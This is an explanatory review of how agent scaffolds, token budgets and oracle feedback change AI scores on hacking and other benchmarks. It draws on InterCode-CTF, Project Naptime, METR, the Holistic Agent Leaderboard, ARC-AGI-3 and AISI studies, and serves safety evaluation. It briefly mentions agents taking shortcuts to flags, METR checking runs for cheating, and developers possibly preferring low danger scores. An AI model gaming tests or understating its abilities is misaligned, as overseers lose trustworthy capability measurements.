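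Other gains in the same audit held up well under a careful rerun. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models raised the score of one model, OpenThinker, from 12.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 exam and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 exam.

These rates may not hold for dangerous-capability tests. The auditors chose fields that already showed signs of trouble, and they could rerun only part of the work they found there. In three of the four audits, the simple method replaced the neural network altogether, whereas a plain hacking agent and an elaborate one both run a large language model, so comparing them tests what the program around the model adds. The reasoning audit is closer to this case, but it compared ways of training a model rather than ways of testing one.

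The simple methods also differ in maturity, since standard solvers for fluid equations have been developed for decades, far longer than ReAct agents. The incentives may be reversed too. Someone who proposes a recommender system wants a high score, but a company that tests its own model for danger may prefer a low one, in which case both the new method and the reference may be weak. Still, the individual faults also occur in hacking tests.

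### InterCode-CTF

The 100 high-school-level tasks in InterCode-CTF come from the hacking practice platform picoCTF. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research list three earlier results. The benchmark's creators solved 40 of 100 tasks with GPT-4 in 2023. Google DeepMind solved 24 of 81 with Gemini 1.0 and took this as a sign of weak hacking ability. In September 2024 the EnIGMA agent solved 72 of 100, and its designers gave much of the credit to new tools for working with interactive programs. In December 2024 Turtayev and colleagues argued that well-known techniques were enough.

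The team started from the benchmark's own agent. It had 10 turns per task and could see only its last five actions and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters. It often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The team gave the agent its whole history, longer results and two more turns. They also switched to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work, and installed programs that the model had tried to use. Finally, they turned on "structured output", an option that makes the model write its commands in a fixed format.

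After these repairs, a ReAct agent running GPT-4o solved 71 of the 85 tasks (83%) in 10 turns, apparently with one attempt at each. The best agent solved 81 (95%), with 30 turns, five attempts and a planning step by a stronger model, o1-preview. The team then built a tree-search agent, which proposed five actions at each step, tried them all and continued from the two most promising. It did no better, but this is weak evidence against tree search because only four tasks were left for it to solve.

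To find out which parts mattered, Turtayev and colleagues changed the best agent in one respect at a time, which is known as an ablation study:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| Smaller model (GPT-4o-mini) for thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 |
| InterCode's command parsing instead of structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
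| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No additional software packages | 78 | 3 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o instead of o1-preview for the plan | 79 | 2 |

Apart from the model, the most valuable part was a setting that stops the agent from writing badly formatted commands. A difference of four tasks or fewer cannot be significant here under the sign test described earlier, so the differences in the other rows may be due to chance.

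The table also helps explain the increase from 83% to 95%. The agent still solved 78 tasks without planning when it had 30 turns and five attempts. So about seven of the ten additional tasks seem to have come from more turns and attempts, and three from planning. Allowing five attempts also partly obscures how much each part of the agent contributes. If a part raises the chance of solving a task from 50% to 70% per attempt, it raises the chance of at least one success in five attempts only from 97% to nearly 100%.

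#### How fair was the comparison?

Turtayev and colleagues compare their 95% result with earlier results of 29%, 40% and 72%. The setups behind these results differ in almost everything that a matched comparison would hold fixed.

The choice of model had a large effect. With the starting agent and one attempt, o1-preview solved 49 of the 85 tasks, nearly twice as many as GPT-4o. DeepMind's result came from Gemini 1.0, an older model from another company, so it helps little in judging the agent design. OpenAI released o1-preview in the same month the EnIGMA paper appeared, so EnIGMA's designers probably did not have a planner that strong.

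The comparison with EnIGMA depends on which tasks are counted. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the 100 tasks because twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two needed a model that could see images, and one had a flag that no longer matched. EnIGMA solved 72 of the original 100, so its score on the remaining 85 is between 67% (if it solved all 15 dropped tasks) and 85% (if it solved none of them). The gap to 95% could therefore be as small as 10 points, and plain ReAct's 83% could be slightly below EnIGMA's score. DeepMind's set is harder to reconstruct, because the exclusions that Turtayev and colleagues list for it would leave 78 tasks, not 81.

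The 95% also comes from five attempts at each task. A lack of feedback probably doesn't explain the low starting scores, because the starting agent already had a form of oracle feedback. It followed a scheme from *InterCode* in which the agent keeps trying until the environment registers success or the turns run out.

A more serious problem is that the team improved its agent over several weeks and describes no held-out tasks. It installed programs after seeing which ones the model tried to use on these tasks, and it added tree search to solve the tasks that remained. The 95% is therefore a score on the tuning set. Some of the changes, such as letting the agent see its whole history, would probably help on any hacking task. RsaCtfTool, a program for breaking weak encryption in such competitions, might help much less elsewhere. The agent solved only three fewer tasks without the additional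 packages, so installing them cannot explain much of the final score, but no ablation can measure how much the team gained from weeks of reading transcripts.

The models may also have seen the answers before. Turtayev and colleagues began to suspect this when an agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck and submitted flags from unrelated tasks, so they ran the test mentioned earlier, in which an agent guessed nine flags without working on the tasks. Seven of the guesses took only one or two turns, which they took as a sign that the tasks were easy. In another case, an agent working on one task used a web address from a different task and found the other task's flag.

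If the best agent solved all nine of the guessed tasks, leaving them out changes its score from 81 of 85 to 72 of 76, which is still 95%. But this removes only the tasks whose flags the model could produce without working, and the model may also have remembered how to solve others. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this may explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini. Later studies have found clearer cases of memorised hacking tasks.

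#### What survives

The best evidence in the study comes from running GPT-4o in different agents on the same 85 tasks. The starting agent solved 43 tasks with ten attempts at each, while the ReAct agent without planning solved 78 with five. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap of 35 tasks, and the starting agent had more attempts. Longer attempts are not a convincing explanation either, because the best agent solved 77 tasks when limited to 10 turns per attempt. That is at most 50 turns per task, half of what the starting agent had across its ten attempts.

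So the benchmark's original agent scored far below what GPT-4o could do, and a few weeks of ordinary work made up most of the difference. Memorised answers may inflate both of GPT-4o's scores, but they could produce the gap between the scores only if they helped one agent much more than the other.

The evidence that a plain agent is better than EnIGMA is much weaker, because nobody in this study ran EnIGMA with the same model, tasks and number of attempts. The result does show that an agent can score very high on InterCode-CTF without interactive tools, which casts doubt on EnIGMA's 72% as evidence that those tools help. The tools might still help on harder tasks.

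### Project Naptime

A few months before the Palisade study, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran another hacking test, Meta's CyberSecEval 2. It asks a model to find a flaw in a short program and give an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. Meta had concluded that language models did poorly, but its test gave the model the whole program at once and required an answer in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning.

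Project Naptime, the agent that Glazunov and Brand built, can reason in writing, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger to watch the program run. It gets up to 16 steps per attempt, and software checks automatically whether an answer works. They announced an improvement of up to 20 times over Meta's paper, with a top score of 1.00 instead of 0.05 on one set of tests and 0.76 instead of 0.24 on another. (A full solution counts as 1 and a partial one as less.)

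Both claims compare Naptime's score after ten or twenty attempts with Meta's score after one. Glazunov and Brand deserve credit for also publishing the fairer comparison, in which they ran Meta's prompt themselves with more attempts. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Tests | Procedure | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
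| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | Meta's prompt with crash detector | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption | Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | Meta's prompt with crash detector | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On the buffer-overflow tests, where the model has to write past the end of a block of memory, most of the gain remains. Naptime scores 0.69 higher with one attempt and 0.80 higher with twenty. The ratio falls from twentyfold to fivefold when both methods get the same number of attempts.

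The memory-corruption tests are less clear. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, and this alone doubled the score of Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. With one attempt, Naptime scores only 0.04 higher than that, so most of its gain over Meta's published 0.16 comes from AddressSanitizer. They also found that some programs contained an easy, unintended way to cause a crash. Removing it cut Naptime's lead at twenty attempts from 0.34 to 0.23. The announced starting score of 0.24 matches none of the four models in the rerun, so the announced comparison probably also mixes models. Turtayev and colleagues nevertheless cite the rise from 24% to 76% as an effect of agent design.

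The gain also depends on the model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and twenty attempts at the buffer-overflow tests, Naptime scored 0.21 and Meta's prompt scored 0.19. With Gemini 1.5 Pro on the repaired memory-corruption tests, Naptime scored lower than Meta's prompt after one attempt (0.22 to 0.27) but much higher after twenty (0.58 to 0.32). Glazunov and Brand think that a model needs a certain level of ability to use so many tools. A model may sometimes just need clearer instructions. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the buffer-overflow tests rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when they added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

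The comparison still gave Naptime more resources, since a Naptime attempt can take 16 steps and an attempt with Meta's prompt is a single reply. More replies would probably not have closed the gap on memory corruption, where the scores for Meta's prompt had almost stopped rising by the twentieth attempt. The rerun also lacks a tuned simple reference, such as a prompt that lets the model reason before answering but gives it no tools. Without such a prompt, readers can't tell how much of Naptime's gain comes from the tools and how much from lifting Meta's ban on reasoning.

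### Cyber testing since these reruns

Both reruns used models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate what models can do in late 2026. InterCode-CTF had already stopped being useful for comparing strong agents by the end of 2024, when Turtayev and colleagues called for harder tests.

Project Zero soon moved from exercises to real software. Willison (2024) reported in November that Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, had found a previously unknown flaw in the database program SQLite, early enough for the developers to fix it before a release. Big Sleep was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.02 on Meta's buffer-overflow tests after twenty attempts with the original prompt. One discovery doesn't measure a gain, but it does show that the low score was a poor guide to the model's usefulness for finding flaws.

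Evaluators have since built much larger and more realistic tests. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers published up to June 2026. (Penetration testing means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.) Among the newer benchmarks, CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in open-source software. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including attacks on a browser's JavaScript engine and on the kernel, the core of an operating system. Agents' scores can differ more on such tests than on the 85 high-school exercises.

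Finding a fair reference is still a problem. He and colleagues write that agents specialised for one kind of attack are hard to compare because their designers use different benchmarks. They also find that capture-the-flag tests tend to overestimate what agents can do against real systems, and that recording only success or failure cannot separate real skill from adaptation to the test.

Developers now also use capture-the-flag platforms to train models by reinforcement learning. If a team compares a model trained this way with a plain agent running a model without that training, the two procedures use different models. A fairer comparison would also run the trained model in the plain agent and test both procedures on tasks from outside the training platform.

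## Controlled comparisons of agent designs

In a controlled comparison of agent designs, researchers run the same version of a model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds and record the cost of each run. Any difference in score must then come from the scaffolds or from chance. The cost matters because a scaffold can raise a score just by calling the model more often, which a much simpler program could also do. Even a controlled comparison can be uneven, because the researchers may have spent months developing one scaffold and an afternoon on the other.

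### METR's experiment of 2024

In March 2024 METR published an early comparison of this kind, using versions of GPT-4 from 2023. METR wanted to estimate how much modest further work on an agent could improve a model's abilities, because a safety test has to leave a margin for such work. It used 195 tasks from 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small website and answering hard science questions. The set was not a test of dangerous abilities, and only two tasks came from a hacking platform. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents.

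METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The basic one had a short prompt and two tools, for running system commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off.

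In the basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30%. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so more work on them might have narrowed this gap. METR's improvements to the scaffold raised the June release's score from 30% to 38%. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±6 points, and METR reports that the difference is not significant. If the scores are treated as independent, the interval for the gain runs from about −0.5 to +16.5 points, which includes both no gain and a large one. A paired calculation would probably have given a narrower interval.

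METR took the result as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has trained the model well for such work. METR had not tried some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations.

METR also ran two published agents on the same model, an August 2023 release of AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with LangChain. Both needed changes to run on METR's system, and the LangChain agent did very poorly until METR gave it the basic agent's way of handling long outputs and slow commands. Even then, both did noticeably worse than the basic agent. METR attributes this to how easily slightly different prompts or scaffolding can make an agent worse by accident.

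A well-known agent can therefore be a weak reference after being ported to a new system. If METR had measured its best agent against the ported AutoGPT, the gain would have looked larger than 8 points, and part of it might have come from faults in the port. One safeguard would be to reproduce an agent's published score before using it as a reference. The experiment also showed that an agent with two tools and a short prompt can be a strong reference if it suits the model and the tasks.

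METR could not test two other well-known agents, Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search (LATS). Both submit several answers and use the feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow.

### Simple references for programming agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested Reflexion, LATS and LDB on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used. Each problem comes with a few example tests, which an agent may run on its program, and separate hidden tests decide the score. When a program fails an example test, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before trying again. LATS explores a branching set of alternative solutions, and LDB follows the program step by step to find the error.

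The three simple references do none of this:

- *Retry* gives the model the same prompt up to five times and stops at the first program that passes the example tests. The temperature stays at zero, but the answers can still differ because language models aren't fully deterministic even then.
- *Warming* is the same except that the temperature rises, from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two. Later answers therefore vary more.
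- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model, Llama 3 8B. If the program fails an example test, it moves to GPT-3.5, then Llama 3 70B and finally GPT-4.

The table gives the average accuracy over five runs and the average cost of one run through all 164 problems at April 2024 prices.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
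| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation (four models) | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best complex agent at about 40% of its cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower than a single answer from GPT-4. Because newer models might have seen the problems in training, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with model versions from June 2023 and got similar results. Warming scored 90.6%, LDB scored 91.2%, and LATS scored 83.5% and cost $360.

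The comparison seems to have been fair to the complex agents. Kapoor and colleagues kept the published settings and asked the designers of LATS about settings missing from their paper. LDB did best with GPT-4 both writing and debugging the code, a setup its designers had not tried. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had proposed a complex agent and compared it with any of the three simple references on HumanEval.

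Escalation is a slightly odd reference because it changes the model as well as the procedure. It scored below a single GPT-4 answer because a cheap model's program sometimes passes the example tests and then fails the hidden ones. It is more useful for testing claims that an agent is cheap. Escalation scored higher and cost less than LDB running on GPT-3.5, which scored 80.2% for $0.63.

The result may not extend far beyond HumanEval. GPT-4 fails only about 17 of the 164 problems on its first answer, so even a clever agent design has little room to improve the score. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reflection and debugging may help with harder programs. Retry and warming also depend on the example tests to determine when to stop.

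### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The same group's next project compared agents on a larger scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cover programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service but not cybersecurity.

On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171 to run, while Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called BrowserUse cost $1,577, with accuracy only two points apart. Because the two runs used different models as well as different scaffolds, they don't show how much of the difference in cost came from the scaffold. Running several models in both scaffolds gives better evidence. Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a team that tested only one company's models would have chosen a different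 scaffold depending on the company.

Kapoor and colleagues compared a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds designed for each of two benchmarks. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repair tasks. If the general scaffold did better in all the remaining comparisons, a sign test gives *p*-values of 0.15 and 0.006, respectively. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

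Some of a specialised scaffold's lead may come from knowledge of the particular test. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) described STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, with a score of 35.8%. STeP's designers had written fixed procedures for WebArena's tasks, such as adding a certain ending to a web address to reach a user's profile. These procedures would fail if the site changed. Of the 17 agent benchmarks in the same paper, only 5 had held-out tasks suited to the kind of ability they were meant to measure, or plans to add such tasks.

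The agent supplied with a benchmark can also be invalid as a reference. The official code for τ-bench, the customer-service test with the impossible bookings, included an agent whose prompt contained worked examples. After paying for the runs, the leaderboard team discovered that some of these examples were test tasks, so it dropped the agent. A new method could have scored lower than this agent and still been better.

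#### A reference that stopped working

The team had assumed that it could use one scaffold across many models. In December 2025 it published a counterexample, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Nicholas Carlini had run several Claude models in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, instead of CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's specialised scaffold:

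| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Each percentage comes from a single run on 45 tasks. For Opus 4.5 the difference is 16 tasks, and a sign test gives a *p*-value of about 0.01 even if the two scaffolds solved as few of the same tasks as possible. CORE-Agent's lead with Opus 4.1 is only four tasks, too few to be significant. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* table, the higher-scoring Opus 4.5 run also cost less, at $87 compared with at least $153.

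The team then corrected grading errors, which raised Claude Code's score from 78% to 95%. CORE-Agent's 42% comes from the old grading, so it should be compared with Claude Code's 78%, and the gain from the scaffold is still 36 points rather than 53.

The post suggests that the jump may have occurred because Anthropic tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or because CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. In either case, the scaffold that gave the leaderboard's best result with Opus 4.1 was a weak reference for the next version. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has since paused updates with new models.

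Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data from 18 models and found that the effect of a scaffold often depends on the model. Switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one made every model they compared more accurate on a benchmark of scientific data analysis. On GAIA, a set of research questions, the same kind of switch made some models more accurate and others less accurate. They also found that scaffolds accounted for more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than models did. That finding depends a good deal on which scaffolds are in the data, and most of the comparisons are with a single general-purpose scaffold.

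Scaffolds with similar scores can also differ in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares coding scaffolds on two models. Scores for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and the intervals for all but the largest difference included zero. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

### METR's scaffolds and commercial agents

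The CORE-Bench result might suggest that evaluators who use simple scaffolds underestimate recent models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by measuring agents' *time horizons* on METR's own tasks, which mostly concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

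METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct scaffold and in Claude Code. It ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million, regardless of scaffold.

To help the commercial agents work, METR added messages telling them how many tokens they had left. It read transcripts from tasks where the agents had done much worse than its own scaffolds. In some cases the grader had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also checked all the runs for cheating.

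Neither difference was significant. In METR's bootstrap, Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of the resampled results, and Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5%. A significant difference at the usual level requires a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%. These shares do not show that the scaffolds are equivalent, because a share near 50% can come from two precise and equal measurements or from two very imprecise ones.

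Only the Opus 4.5 comparison tests a more elaborate agent against a simple reference. In the GPT-5 comparison, the reference, Triframe, is the complicated design, and the commercial agent, Codex, is a fairly plain loop. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR probably compared each commercial agent with the better of its two scaffolds for that model. This makes the reference strong, but chance would slightly inflate its scores if METR chose the scaffold using the same tasks.

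METR considered several reasons why the commercial agents might have performed below their potential. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its horizon. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in it, though METR doubted that the horizon would more than double. The agents also showed habits from their usual work with people. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used up most of them in a script that didn't print the answers.

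Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench, but Claude Code gave it no measurable gain on METR's tasks. The difference in tasks may fully explain this. But the reference agents also differed, and I suspect CORE-Agent was a weak reference for this model. Testing Opus 4.5 with a plain ReAct agent on CORE-Bench would help settle the question.

### One model in two harnesses

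A much larger effect appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The games do not test dangerous capabilities. Scores depend on how few actions a model needs compared with people, not only on the share of games it solves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. These are the results at four of the six reasoning settings, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

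| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the two harnesses' best scores, and they come from different settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 points at the high setting. Extra resources cannot explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that the model solved in both harnesses at the same setting.

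OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely mechanism in July, for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

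The 99.9% result shows that Astra can learn and play these games when it keeps what it has worked out, so 62.7% would be a poor estimate of its best performance. The Provider Adapter mostly prevents the loss of information and does not supply a strategy for the games. In this it is similar to Turtayev and colleagues' fix for an agent that could see only its last five actions. Because the test changed both settings together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

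The gap does not show that Astra is that much better than other models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes both results, but keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The gap also does not predict how much a hacking score would rise, since that depends on how much information the hacking scaffold was losing.

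### When to try a complex scaffold

A simple scaffold is enough if a model using it already exceeds the level at which a company must add safeguards, because better elicitation would not change the decision to add them. If the model scores below that level, evaluators need to try stronger scaffolds too before concluding that it is safe.

The developer's own agent is an obvious candidate because the developer may have trained the model to work in it, and attackers can often use it as easily as anyone else. Long tasks are another reason to look beyond a simple loop, particularly if transcripts show the model repeatedly working out the same thing or losing track of earlier results. In that case, the evaluators should first repair the simple scaffold's memory. Otherwise, they will attribute gains from a complex agent's better memory to its planning or its extra copies of the model.

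Evaluators should also repeat the comparison for each new generation of models, even if the tasks have not changed. CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.1 but a poor one for its successor, Opus 4.5.

To estimate a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best. Doing this on the tasks used for the final score would reintroduce the selection error described earlier. METR instead uses a small development set to choose among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and other scaffolds, and to fix spurious failures. It then makes six runs per task on a separate, larger test set. A team with a new scaffold could choose its reference the same way, then give both agents the same token budget on the test set.

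## Controlled comparisons of token budgets and repeated attempts

An elaborate agent usually makes more calls to the model than a plain one, which could have used the same tokens to work for longer or to start again. Until the plain agent is tested with the same token budget, extra compute may explain the elaborate agent's gain as well as its design does, and is the simpler explanation. Evaluators who match the budgets still have to decide how large the shared budget should be.

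Like the number of attempts, the size of a matched budget can determine which method scores higher, so comparing the two methods over a range of budgets is safer.

### Drawing success against tokens

Evaluators can do this with runs they have already recorded. They let an agent work on every task up to a high limit and note how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. If that number is κ<sub>*i*</sub> for run *i*, the score at a smaller budget *t* is

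*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ **1**(κ<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *t*),

where *N* is the number of runs and **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A run that never succeeds always counts as 0. Suppose an agent has five runs with a limit of 10 million tokens, and three of them succeed, after 0.4, 1.5 and 6 million. The curve rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 1.5 million and 60% at 6 million.

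The calculation assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have acted the same way until the budget ran out. This is reasonable if the agent doesn't know its budget. An agent that knows it has little left may hurry to submit an answer, so cutting off a longer run could understate what it would have achieved with the smaller budget.

A curve can flatten because the agent keeps working without success or because it has stopped. Only the first is evidence that more tokens don't help.

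Token counts grow faster than the number of steps, because the model processes the entire history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 100 steps use about 5 million tokens in total.

### The AISI study

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for 12 models and seven benchmarks. The AISI team ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added earlier AISI data from two hacking tests, which covered ten models on one test and five on the other.

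The main experiment used one ReAct-style agent with three simple additions: a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, compaction to shorten long histories, and up to 999 answer submissions. A separate model ended a run if the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. Each tested model had ten runs per task, five with oracle feedback and five without.

For each benchmark, the team estimated the budget that published evaluations usually allow, then measured how much the average score rose between that budget and their own limit:

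| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (upper end) | Tested budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

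McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures. The gains are averages over six models, so the figures are probably the spread between models and not confidence intervals. The FrontierMath gain also rests on only 12 tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half tasks.

The rows are hard to compare because the budgets rise by different factors, from about 1.4 times on TerminalBench to 625 times on HealthBench. Hardly any runs on SWE-Bench Pro used the additional tokens. Only 0.3% of the runs with feedback and 7.9% of those without it reached the limit, and most of the others ended because the agent answered correctly or was repeating itself. A plain agent with 16 million tokens is therefore about as good a reference as this setup can provide, but a scaffold that gets a stuck agent moving again might still benefit from more tokens. Some published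 SWE-Bench Pro tests stop at the equivalent of about 0.5 million tokens, which could make a much weaker reference.

On the hacking tests, AISI had used larger budgets. One test consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and the curves of all ten models were still rising at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as rising if

(*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2

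is at least one percentage point, where *y* is the score and "cap" is the token limit. The formula converts the gain from the last doubling of the budget into a gain per tenfold increase. This is a low bar. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, it takes only two of 355 runs that first succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens. So 50 million tokens was not a ceiling for any of these models, but the test doesn't establish that a much larger budget would add much.

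The other hacking test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so after completing most of the steps. These results come from only five runs per model on a single task.

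Newer models also gained more from extra tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the rank correlation between a model's release date and the steepness of its curve was 0.94. With each generation, a reference procedure with a fixed token budget may therefore fall further short of what the same plain agent could do with a larger one. This won't happen on every test, since the steepness of the curves had almost no relation to release date on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. In one joint test, more tokens hardly helped.

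### What feedback adds

In the runs without oracle feedback, the software replied only that it had saved the answer. The table shows how much resubmission raised the share of successful runs above the share that succeeded with their first answer:

| Benchmark | With oracle feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 points | 9.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 points | 12.7 points |
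| HealthBench | 15.7 points | 12.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 points | 8.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |

Feedback significantly affected eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, about 24% of first answers were right in both conditions. Resubmission raised this to about 50% with feedback and 33% without. The feedback let the agent know it should keep looking, but gave no hint of the right answer. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the agent was repeating its answer.

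If a team gives oracle feedback to its new method but not to the reference procedure, it could therefore measure a 16-point gain on this exam that comes from the feedback alone.

Even the 9.3 points overstate what someone could get from a model without a way to check its answers. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, although neither the agent nor a user would have known which one. When they scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro showed no drop, because models kept correct answers once they found them. A small pilot suggests that another model can often pick the right submission on some benchmarks, so part of the loss may be avoidable.

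Repeated submission also gives a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of ten wrong answers will pass. McFadyen and colleagues checked their grader for Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models and found that it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so this problem can't explain their results on that benchmark.

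#### When an attacker would have feedback

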